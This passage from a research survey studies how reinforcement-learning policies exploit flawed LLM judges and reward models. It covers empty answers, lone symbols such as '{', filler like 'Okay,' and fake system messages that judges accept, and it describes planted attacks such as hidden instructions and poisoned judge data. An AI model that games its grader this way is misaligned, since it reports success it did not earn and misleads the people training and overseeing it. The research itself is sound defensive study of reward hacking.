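Zhao and colleagues suggest that a capable judge may solve the problem itself and then compare the reference answer with its own solution instead of with the response. They sometimes saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this, but rarely saw it in other models. If the explanation is right, hiding the question should help, because then the judge has nothing to solve. On two mathematics benchmarks, hiding it cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate from 88% to zero (GSM8K) and from 79% to 3% (MATH). On NaturalReasoning, one of the general benchmarks, the rate only fell from 62% to 50%, so something else must also be causing false positives. Hiding the question also makes judging harder outside mathematics, where a judge often needs it to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

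The judge's acceptance of "{" as 0.3 may be a similar failure. In both cases the judge supplies the answer missing from the response, either by working it out or by taking it from the reference. The gibberish is harder to explain this way, because the judge's reasoning never connected it to the reference answer.

Another proposed cause is that some judges reason before ruling. In Huang and colleagues' tests, these judges did much worse than xVerify, which outputs only a verdict. Huang and colleagues' first explanation is that a judge's written reasoning can go wrong partway through, and a misleading phrase in the response can steer what the judge writes next. Their second is that a verdict-only judge's training concentrates on separating right answers from wrong ones, which may teach it to ignore superficial features of the text. A judge that has to learn to write whole explanations may pick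 up accidental associations between style and correctness.

But a bare verdict can't be enough to protect a judge. The general-purpose judges in Zhao and colleagues' main test also had to output a single word, yes or no, and some of them accepted most of the empty responses. Zhao and colleagues also tried asking four of these judges to reason first, taking the majority verdict of five attempts. The results went in both directions:

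- Qwen2.5-7B got much worse, with its average rate rising from 13% to 40%.
- Qwen2.5-72B improved overall, from 67% to 51%, but on GSM8K it rose from 88% to 96%.
- Llama 3 8B improved from 86% to 43% on MATH.

The experiment changed reasoning and voting at once, so it can't separate their effects. Still, Qwen2.5-72B's result on GSM8K fits Christiano's argument that copies of a model fail together.

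The judges that did well in both sets of tests were specially trained to give bare verdicts, and the training may matter more than the format. But training for accuracy can also make a judge easier to fool. The judge that Huang and colleagues had improved accepted 18.8% of their fakes on average, compared with 12.3% for the model they started from, which no policy exploited in training despite that rate. For fakes that began with a claim to be correct, the acceptance rate rose from 22% to 35%. For random characters it fell from 21% to 11%, although gibberish was one of the two exploits that the policy later used against the improved judge.

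A likely reason is that the training examples came from real attempts at the problems. The judge could learn from them to recognise equivalent answers in unusual notation, but could learn little about responses that contain no answer. A judge with practice at finding equivalences may then find them where there are none, as with the set containing 0.3. However, Huang and colleagues also gave the two models different prompts, which may account for some of the added weakness. The original model saw only the two answers and was told to reject nonsense such as random strings. The improved judge also saw the question, but was not told to reject nonsense.

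Further training can also make a judge less likely to accept empty responses. The developers of Multi-sub RM trained it from Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 graded responses. It accepts 1% of empty responses on average, compared with 13% for the original model, even though those grades came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts most empty responses.

### Whether larger judges are safer

Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues disagree about how a judge's size affects how often it accepts empty responses. Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty responses, but its verdicts on ordinary answers were close to useless. The acceptance rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. They concluded that medium-sized judges are the best choice.

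They also offer a tentative explanation for this pattern. The smallest model may look only for literal matches, so it rejects almost anything that differs from the reference. Slightly larger models can detect a loose resemblance but can't check the details, so they accept too many answers. Medium-sized models compare the answers properly. The largest are good enough at mathematics that they may start solving the problem themselves.

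Huang and colleagues found that larger judges mostly accepted fewer fake answers. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the average acceptance rate was 6.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, 3.7% at 7 billion and 1.2% at 72 billion. But the 32-billion-parameter model accepted 17% of the fakes that came with a vague justification, while the 14- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted none. Models specialised in mathematics accepted more fakes at every size tested, including 12% at 72 billion parameters.

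The contrast is starkest for Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 67% of the empty responses in one study and 0.4% of the lone symbols in the other. The prompts probably account for much of this. Zhao and colleagues showed the judge the question, and Huang and colleagues' prompt for general-purpose judges left it out. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, their results for mathematics came to resemble Huang and colleagues':

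| Benchmark | 7B, with question | 72B, with question | 7B, without question | 72B, without question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12.8% | 87.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 22.1% | 78.7% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| AIME | 3.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| NaturalReasoning | 15.2% | 62.3% | 2.3% | 50.1% |

When the prompt omits the question, the larger judge does at least as well as the smaller one on all three mathematics benchmarks. It still does far worse on NaturalReasoning, and Huang and colleagues ran their pattern tests only on mathematics. So a larger judge may well be safer when comparing two mathematical answers, but we have no good reason yet to expect the same on general questions.

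### Attacks that people plant

People also attack judges on purpose. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which attackers hide instructions in the text being judged, corrupt the judge's training data or reword its rubric. Many of these attacks work well. One method that uses optimisation to write the hidden instructions succeeded in 89% to 99% of attempts. In another study, corrupting 1% of a judge's training data tripled the scores of the attacker's model. Changes to a rubric can be especially hard to notice. In one case, the judge still performed well on the standard benchmark, but its accuracy at judging harmlessness fell by up to 27.9%.

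Such attacks show that some inputs fool the judge, but not that a policy would find them during training. The attacker often has access to the judge's parameters, training data or instructions, and can use strings that a policy would never write. The same limit applies to most of the 13 types of fake that Huang and colleagues tested, since the researchers wrote 11 of them and only two came from the policy.

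### Strings that a policy might write

Li and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by searching for exploits among strings that a language model is likely to produce. Their method works on judges that answer yes or no. Such a judge computes a score for each word, and its verdict depends on the difference:

$$F = z_{\text{No}} - z_{\text{Yes}}$$

The search for strings that the judge will accept starts by showing the judge model a question and a cue that a solution comes next. It collects the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability, extends them one token at a time up to a length of seven, and keeps the most probable strings at each stage. It then puts each string into the real grading prompt as the response and keeps those that the judge accepts. After repeating this for 50 questions, it ranks the strings by how many questions they work on.

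The resulting strings have a *perplexity* between 1 and 100. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and a value of 100 means that the model is about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely options. Methods that optimise directly against a model often produce attack strings with a perplexity in the millions, which a policy would almost never write by chance. However, the search measures perplexity with the judge, and a policy may assign the same string a different probability, so a low value makes it plausible that a policy would write the string, but only a training run can show that it does.

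Li and colleagues ran the search on six general-purpose judges and four benchmarks. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the collection of strings it found succeeded on more than 90% of questions, counting a question as a success if any string worked on it. A collection can contain hundreds of strings, and the median success rate for a single string was about 30%. Some individual strings did much better, including ordinary ones. When "Okay," replaced wrong answers to MATH problems, Qwen3-30B accepted it 85% of the time.

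The strings were much less effective when Li and colleagues added them to the end of a wrong solution. On average, Omni-Judge then accepted 58% of these responses, a small Llama model accepted 28%, and the Qwen and Gemma judges accepted at most 23%. Multi-sub RM accepted none. During training, a policy that still tries to solve problems would therefore gain little from adding such a string, and much more from giving up on the solution, as the policies in the collapsed runs did.

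Li and colleagues then trained policies without giving them any of the strings. They trained a policy with half a billion parameters on 500 MATH problems, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, in ten runs from different random starting points. In five runs, the judge accepted at least 200 wrong outputs out of 8,000. On GSM8K, this happened in three runs out of ten. A policy with 7 billion parameters solved more problems and relied less on the judge's errors, but the judge still accepted between 96 and 191 of its wrong outputs in each of three runs.

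In these runs, the judge accepted roughly 13,000 wrong outputs across both benchmarks, and 88% of them were completely empty. The search can't return an empty string because it starts at one token. Only about 2% of the outputs imitated the formatting of a chat conversation, a family of exploits that the search had found. The researchers see the runs as confirmation that policies end up using the same kinds of exploit as the search finds, but the outputs support this only in part.

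General-Verifier shows that a test with fixed strings can be misleading. In Li and colleagues' tests, it was the most resistant of the four specialised judges on three of the four benchmarks, and it never accepted more than 4% of the wrong answers. Yet when they used it as the reward, all five training runs collapsed. The policy's solutions stopped before reaching an answer, and the judge generated an answer itself while grading them and then accepted it.

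## How reinforcement learning finds a judge's flaws

Huang and colleagues found a result that still needs explaining. No policy exploited their original judge in training, even though it accepted about one in eight of their fake answers, but the more accurate version was exploited.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin propose an explanation in *Which Loopholes Get Found*. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. A pattern's *propensity* is the share of the policy's outputs that show it before training starts. Multiplying this by the judge's false positive rate for the pattern gives its *exposure*, which is how often the pattern earns a reward at the start. With N outputs in each training step, the expected number of rewards per step is

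$$N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{false positive rate}$$

Suppose a training run samples 256 outputs per step. One pattern appears in 2% of them and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, so it earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A second pattern appears in 1% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so it earns about 2.3. The policy should exploit the first pattern first, although someone who had tested only the judge would have worried more about the second.

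An early lead matters because growth feeds on itself. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that GRPO's average update resembles the replicator equation, a mathematical model of natural selection. Kinds of answer that score above average become more common, and the rest become rarer. In the simplest case there are only two kinds. If *p* is the share of one kind, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \propto [p(1-p)]^2 \times (\text{its average advantage} - \text{the other kind's})$$

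While a pattern's share *p* is small, it grows at a rate roughly proportional to *p* squared, so a pattern that starts half as common takes about twice as long to become dominant. If its share is zero, it stays at zero however highly the judge would score it.

Wei Dai worried about this kind of unintelligent search. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, also noted that an overseer's adversary might be "a relatively stupid optimization process".

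### Why hard prompts favour exploits

The value of a reward in GRPO depends on the other answers in the group. Suppose the judge accepts a share *q* of eight answers to a prompt. The rewards are ones and zeros, so their mean is *q*, and their squared differences from the mean add up to 8*q*(1 − *q*). The training software divides this sum by 7 and takes the square root to get the standard deviation. (The earlier example with sixteen answers divided by the full number of answers, which makes little difference.) An accepted answer's advantage is then

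$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts only the exploit, *q* is 1/8 and the advantage is 2.47. If the judge also accepts five honest answers, *q* is 6/8 and the advantage is 0.54. Training therefore reinforces the same exploit 4.6 times as strongly on the harder prompt.

The judge will also reject the exploit some of the time, and those rejections push the other way. Averaged over both outcomes, a pattern's advantage is proportional to

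$$\frac{\text{false positive rate} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

A pattern therefore becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the average answer. If the judge accepts a pattern 60% of the time, the expression equals +1.0 when the judge accepts 20% of all answers and −0.1 when it accepts 65%. On easy prompts, the policy gets more reward by solving the problem than by using the pattern.

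### Thirty-six training runs

To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues chose 14 patterns whose propensities they could control. Thirteen came from Huang and colleagues' fakes, and the other was the opening phrases that Zhao and colleagues had studied. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. They made three versions of the policy, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4% in the third.

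They measured each judge's false positive rate for each pattern by submitting the pattern as the answer to 471 problems. They measured the propensities by sampling 4,000 answers from the fine-tuned policy. They recorded every exposure before training began. The hard set contained problems that the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy set contained problems it had solved five to seven times.

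Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, both sets of problems and all three versions of the policy. Another nine tested three more judges on the hard problems, and the last three used a policy with no patterns added. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 256 outputs per step. A pattern counted as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted outputs had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

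The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 21 runs that combined added patterns with hard problems, and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. In all 12 runs where it exploited the judge, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false positive rate in only six of these runs, the highest propensity in only two, and neither in five.

The result on easy problems fits the advantage formula. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted answer's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on the hard set. The judges were equally strict with exploits on both sets, accepting 14.7% of them. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, but even without that step, the advantage would have been about twice as large on the hard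 problems.

The 12 exploited runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not fully independent. The added patterns had also replaced a large share of the fine-tuning examples, about a quarter. The researchers therefore did six more runs with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure would disagree with one of its two factors. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

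| Pair | Judge | Pattern | Propensity | False positive rate | Rewards per step | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| 1 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Vague justification | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| 2 | Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes |
| 2 | Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| 3 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Vague justification | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
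| 3 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

Picking the winner by exposure was correct in all six runs. Picking by false positive rate alone would have been wrong for the first two pairs, and picking by propensity alone would have been wrong for the third.

Exposure also roughly predicts when a pattern will become exploited. In the main runs, the exploited patterns earned 234 to 804 rewards before they counted as exploited, and the number of steps this took was nearly inversely proportional to exposure. The researchers' fitted curve predicts that the pattern earning 3.1 rewards per step would become exploited at about step 89, and the one earning 2.3 at about step 119. All six later runs fell within the predicted range, but they took only 62% to 73% as many steps as the central prediction.

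The case for exposure is weaker when it is used only to predict whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all. Across the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97% of the time, and the false positive rate alone did so 94% of the time. The gap may be small partly because the highest dose in the design was only 13 times the lowest, while the false positive rates ran from zero to about 90%. Natural propensities could easily vary by much more, and then the false positive rate alone would be a worse guide. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than chance, at 38%.

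Huang and colleagues' original judge and their improved version were both among the seven. On hard problems, the policy exploited the improved judge in all three runs but the original in only one. Each version of the policy faced both judges, so differences in how prone the policies were to exploit a judge can't explain this. The improved judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. The two judges' average rates across all 13 types of fake had been much closer, so the averages didn't show the nearly fivefold difference on "{", one of the strings that Huang and colleagues' policy came to produce.

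In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step took off, and the original judge's one exploited run was the only one in which a pattern exceeded that level. The same threshold, set on the first four judges, correctly predicted whether an exploit would occur in eight of the nine runs with the other three. One of those three, Qwen3.6-35B from 2026, accepted "{" on 85% of problems and almost nothing else. The researchers also tested Qwen3.8-27B, which accepted no pattern on more than 1.5% of problems, but they didn't train against it because no pattern could have earned even 0.2 rewards per step.

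### When one exploit replaces another

Exposure describes the policy before training, so it predicts only which exploit emerges first. In three of the four runs with the first two pairs in the table, the rival pattern took off 10, 20 and 130 steps after the pattern that took off first, and had replaced it by the end of the run.

This happens because an exploit raises the average it is compared with. Suppose the pattern with a 60% acceptance rate comes to fill nearly every group. The judge now accepts about 60% of all answers, so the pattern's expected advantage falls to zero. The pattern with a 90% acceptance rate has an expected advantage of about +0.6, and it grows if the policy still produces it. In all six runs where Lyu and colleagues saw a later exploit, including one in which they had blocked another pattern, the later exploit had a higher false positive rate than the first. In the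 fourth run with those two pairs, the policy had stopped producing the better-accepted pattern, and the first exploit stayed in place.

Early in training, the policy's existing tendencies strongly influence which of the judge's flaws it exploits. If training continues, the policy can eventually exploit the judge's worst flaw, provided it still occasionally produces outputs that trigger it. The final outputs of a collapsed run may therefore show a different exploit from the one that started the collapse.

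### How rare a flaw can be

The exploitation in these experiments depended on the added patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 outputs from the original policy matched any of the 14 patterns. Even a judge that accepted every match would have given fewer than 0.03 rewards per step, about one-seventieth of the threshold. The three unseeded runs showed no exploitation. If the timing curve held at that rate, a takeover would take around 11,000 steps, slightly more than the first DeepSeek-R1 run. This is a large extrapolation, because the curve was fitted to exposures above 1.92.

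Christiano's measure of complexity expresses these rates in bits. The natural patterns, at one in 9,200 outputs, come to about 13 bits. In the main runs, exploits took off only when at least one output in 133 contained the pattern and earned a reward, which is about 7 bits. Exposure in bits is the sum of one term for how often the policy produces the pattern and another for how often the judge accepts it. The example pattern that the policy produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time comes to 5.64 plus 0.74, or about 6.4 bits. The one produced 1% of the time and accepted 90% of the time comes to 6.64 plus 0.15, or about 6.8.

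*Selection pressure* can be measured in bits too. If the judge accepted one answer in a group of eight and the trainer kept only that one, it would become eight times as probable, which is 3 bits of selection. If the judge accepted six, the selection would be 0.4 bits. A GRPO step applies only a small part of this, but the steps add up because each batch comes from a policy that earlier steps have changed. A pattern that appears in 1% of outputs needs less than 7 bits to appear in almost all of them, and several patterns got most of the way there within 100 steps.

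The harder part is producing the exploit often enough at the start. A run of 300 steps draws 76,800 outputs, so a 16-bit pattern should appear about once, but the exploited patterns had been rewarded hundreds of times before they took off. By that standard, these runs searched much less deeply than the 27 bits Christiano felt fairly safe with. This is only mildly reassuring about longer runs, because training could also reach a rare exploit through a series of more common ones that each earn some reward. This may have happened in *Gaia2*, where the agent's code-like messages grew steadily more complex.

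Other policies have found exploits without help, including those of Huang and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Li and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi note that in Li and colleagues' collapsed runs on MATH, the policy had mostly settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps. So the rarity that Lyu and colleagues measured applies only to one policy and 14 known patterns. A weaker policy finds more of its prompts hard and may more often stop without answering, and both would make exploitation more likely. The most direct test of the theory would be to measure exposure before a run in which a policy goes on to find an exploit unaided, which no one has yet done.

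### Errors that slow training and errors that wreck it

Exposure doesn't say how much harm an exploit will do. Some judges make a great many mistakes without ruining a policy. If the errors are random, Rad and colleagues show that the direction of learning depends on a single number:

$$J = \text{share of right answers accepted} - \text{share of wrong answers accepted}$$

When J is above zero, training makes wrong answers rarer, and noise mainly slows the improvement. When J is below zero, training makes the policy worse. The same boundary appeared in an experiment that trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with random errors added. Even when J is above zero, noise can lower scores if training time is limited. Gupta and Joshi report that with J at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were rejected right answers and 14.6 when most were accepted wrong ones, compared with 20.8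 without errors.

This theory assumes that a judge's errors don't depend on what the answer looks like. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when they do. They trained models on sums with decimals and added faults to an otherwise exact checker. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with it but mostly still did the arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% when trained with a sound checker. When the word was "python", the model began to write imitation code with an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

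What separates the two words is how good the answers that contain them tend to be. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to the answers containing it:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here S is the set of answers with trigger *t*, and A* is the advantage under perfect checking. Common triggers led to collapse when their value was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers tended to fade when their value was negative but often spread when it was positive, because training reinforced the right answers that contained them. An empty answer is never right, so it causes collapse once it is common enough to spread.

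The checker's overall error rate poorly predicted how much its errors would harm training. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct number. When the researchers limited this fault to answers on one side of the correct number, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse. Systematic rejection of correct answers did much less harm. A checker that rejected every English answer merely delayed learning. One model switched to Chinese, another padded its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic.

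Even systematic false positives can be fairly harmless. Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 Python tasks whose original tests accepted some incorrect programs. A second set of runs used much larger test suites for the same tasks. After 400 steps, the weak tests had inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but on new tasks the two sets of models differed by only 0.2 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests stayed near 15% throughout.

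Zhang could predict from the untrained model's programs which tasks would reward wrong code (a rank correlation of 0.80), and the untrained models already made mostly the same mistakes. Training rewarded these existing errors but did not make them more common. One likely reason is that each mistake worked on only one task. A "{" that fools a judge on most problems earns rewards across the whole batch, but a wrong program that passes one task's three weak tests is useless on the next task. In the largest group of wrong programs that Zhang examined, all 55 were different, so there was no shared trick to reinforce. Zhang limits the claim to small models and short runs.

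It also matters whether an error changes which answer scores higher. If a judge adds 0.2 to every score, the addition cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean score. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* using access-control rules, which are programs that allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to say which features had caused a decision, a task for which they could compute the right answer exactly. Each training run lasted 150 steps and used either the exact score or one of seven kinds of faulty checker.

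Training with the exact checker raised the model's true score from 0.73 to 0.87. One faulty checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it couldn't detect padding. The model learned to cite up to eight or nine features where about three mattered, and its true score fell to between 0.64 and 0.67 while the checker's scores were nearly perfect. Another checker scored only the allow-or-block decision and gave full marks to almost every answer, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Checkers that got the scores wrong but kept answers in roughly the right order did little or no harm. One of them, a Claude Haiku judge, overrated the model's answers at the start but still trained it to 0.87.

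Where errors did change the order, Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that checkers that overrate answers do 2.3 times as much damage as checkers that underrate them, for the same amount of misranking. Overrating also did more damage when they repeated the experiment with other software and another model, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The second estimate was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The padding exploit did far less damage the second time, between 0.02 and 0.10 points instead of 0.22, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference.

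Once a policy produces both right answers and accepted wrong ones, the balance can tip towards either. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when the wrong ones gain. For each group of answers, let *s* be the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to make that group more probable. The groups are G (right), H (wrong but accepted) and N (rejected), and *h* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. That share grows when

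$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + h\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The left term is positive if the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over right answers. The right term is never negative and grows with *h*, so errors can help produce more errors. In a small simulation, accuracy rose when the starting share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the start when it was 50%.

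Moya and colleagues then trained a language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. They had first fine-tuned the model to produce correct answers as often as wrong answers that the checker would accept. By the end of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

The rewards from that run could not have revealed the problem. Moya and colleagues prove this by imagining two worlds in which the checker gives identical verdicts, but every accepted answer is right in one world and some are wrong in the other. Because training uses only the verdicts, it produces the same outputs, rewards and updates in both worlds. A monitor that uses only those records and the checker's verdicts therefore can't distinguish the two worlds. To distinguish them, someone has to judge some of the accepted answers by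 other means.

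## Reward models and the outputs they overrate

When a judge model can only accept or reject, a policy learns nothing until one of its answers is accepted. A reward model scores every answer, so training can favour the least bad answer in a group even when all of them are bad. These scores give an optimiser more information as it moves towards a flaw in the reward model.

### How scores come from choices

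Training fits a reward model's scores to raters' choices between pairs of answers. For one comparison, the usual training loss, as Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, write it, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_w) - R(x, y_l)\big)$$

R is the reward model's score, *x* the prompt, *y_w* the answer the rater preferred, *y_l* the answer the rater rejected, and σ the logistic function. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores one point lower, so training pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's.

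The comparisons constrain the scores only for the kinds of answer that raters saw. If longer answers were better throughout the data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, with no comparison involving a rambling 3,000-word answer to correct it. A policy rewarded for length will then produce long, rambling answers unlike any that raters saw.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can push a reward model's score before quality suffers. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This *gold* model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of the labels to train smaller *proxy* reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a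 proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* draws *n* answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from the original policy with the *KL divergence*. To compute it, take the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become, and average over the answers the optimised system gives. For best-of-n it depends only on *n*:

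$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With distance *d* defined as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, α measures how fast true reward rises at first, and β measures how strongly the reward model's errors then lower it.

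As an illustration with invented constants, take α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

True reward peaks at *d* = α/2β, which is 2 here, and would fall back to zero at about 24 million samples. The proxy score keeps rising down the table. For reinforcement learning, true reward peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it reaches its maximum of 1.36 at a distance of 2.7 and falls back to zero at 7.4.

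Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

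Random error can't explain the fall. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of a rise in proxy score that reflects real quality is

$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

When the two variances are equal, true reward rises half as much as the proxy score and never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers outside the range the reward model learned from.

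One of their examples shows that the gold model makes mistakes too. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the proxy picks "A sponge". With 100, it picks an answer about a tornado, which the gold model scores much lower. With 30,000, it picks one about a pothole, which the gold model prefers to the sponge. The curves describe how far the proxy departs from this imperfect gold model.

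### What later work has confirmed and revised

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train the policy on the preference pairs themselves, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning also fits these methods. The paper used GPT-4's verdicts in place of true reward. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

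Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain the fall in true reward under best-of-n as a *winner's curse*. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item, and the top-scoring answer of many is often one that the reward model overrated. The researchers also state a theorem that, for every true reward, the average can change direction at most once as *n* grows. This holds if quality rises and then falls with the proxy score, but not in general. For example, suppose answers are good only if their proxy score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top thousandth. The chance of picking a good answer then rises from 40% with one sample to 61% with three, falls to 5% with fifty and rises again to 63% with a thousand.

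Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, the attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

They tested how the gain depends on *M* with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log *M* fitted far better than *M* or its square root, though log *M* fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log *M*, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and did not train one.

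Accuracy on a fixed test may also be a poor guide to how well a reward model holds up under optimisation. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss resist optimisation equally well. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that pick the better of two stories directly with judges that reason in writing first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold model on stories written by people. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak.

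One policy trained with a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters peaked at a gold Elo rating (calculated from pairwise wins, as in chess) of 803, then fell to 501. By that point, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge had reached 542. However, the two kinds of judge had also learned by different methods, and the gold model gave direct verdicts, which may have favoured judges that did the same. A limited check with another gold model was inconclusive.

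Theory suggests that a KL penalty works only if very large errors in the reward model are rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high score despite the penalty while being no better than the original model. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

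### Searching for overrated text

Ordinary optimisation isn't a very efficient way to find a reward model's worst mistakes. Bukharin and colleagues trained policies against three leading reward models for three times as long as it took to get the best results. Human judges preferred the answer the reward model had scored lower in only about a fifth of the resulting attacks. In a similar run with a simulated gold model, many of the overoptimised answers were still good, despite quirks such as too much formatting.

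Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacking policy to find text on which two reward models disagree. The attacker's reward is

$$R_1 - \lambda R_2$$

R₁ is the score from the model under attack, R₂ is the score from a second reward model, and λ is usually greater than 1. The attacker earns this reward only if R₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Without this condition, it could succeed by writing text that both models score low.

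Disagreement was a useful sign of bad text only when it was large. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 among ordinary answers and −0.70 among the attacker's answers. The table gives the share of attacks that human judges confirmed, based on 50 examples per method for each model.

| Reward model attacked | Ordinary overoptimization | Adv-RM | Example of overrated text |
|---|---|---|---|
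| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% | Repeats the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% | No punctuation |

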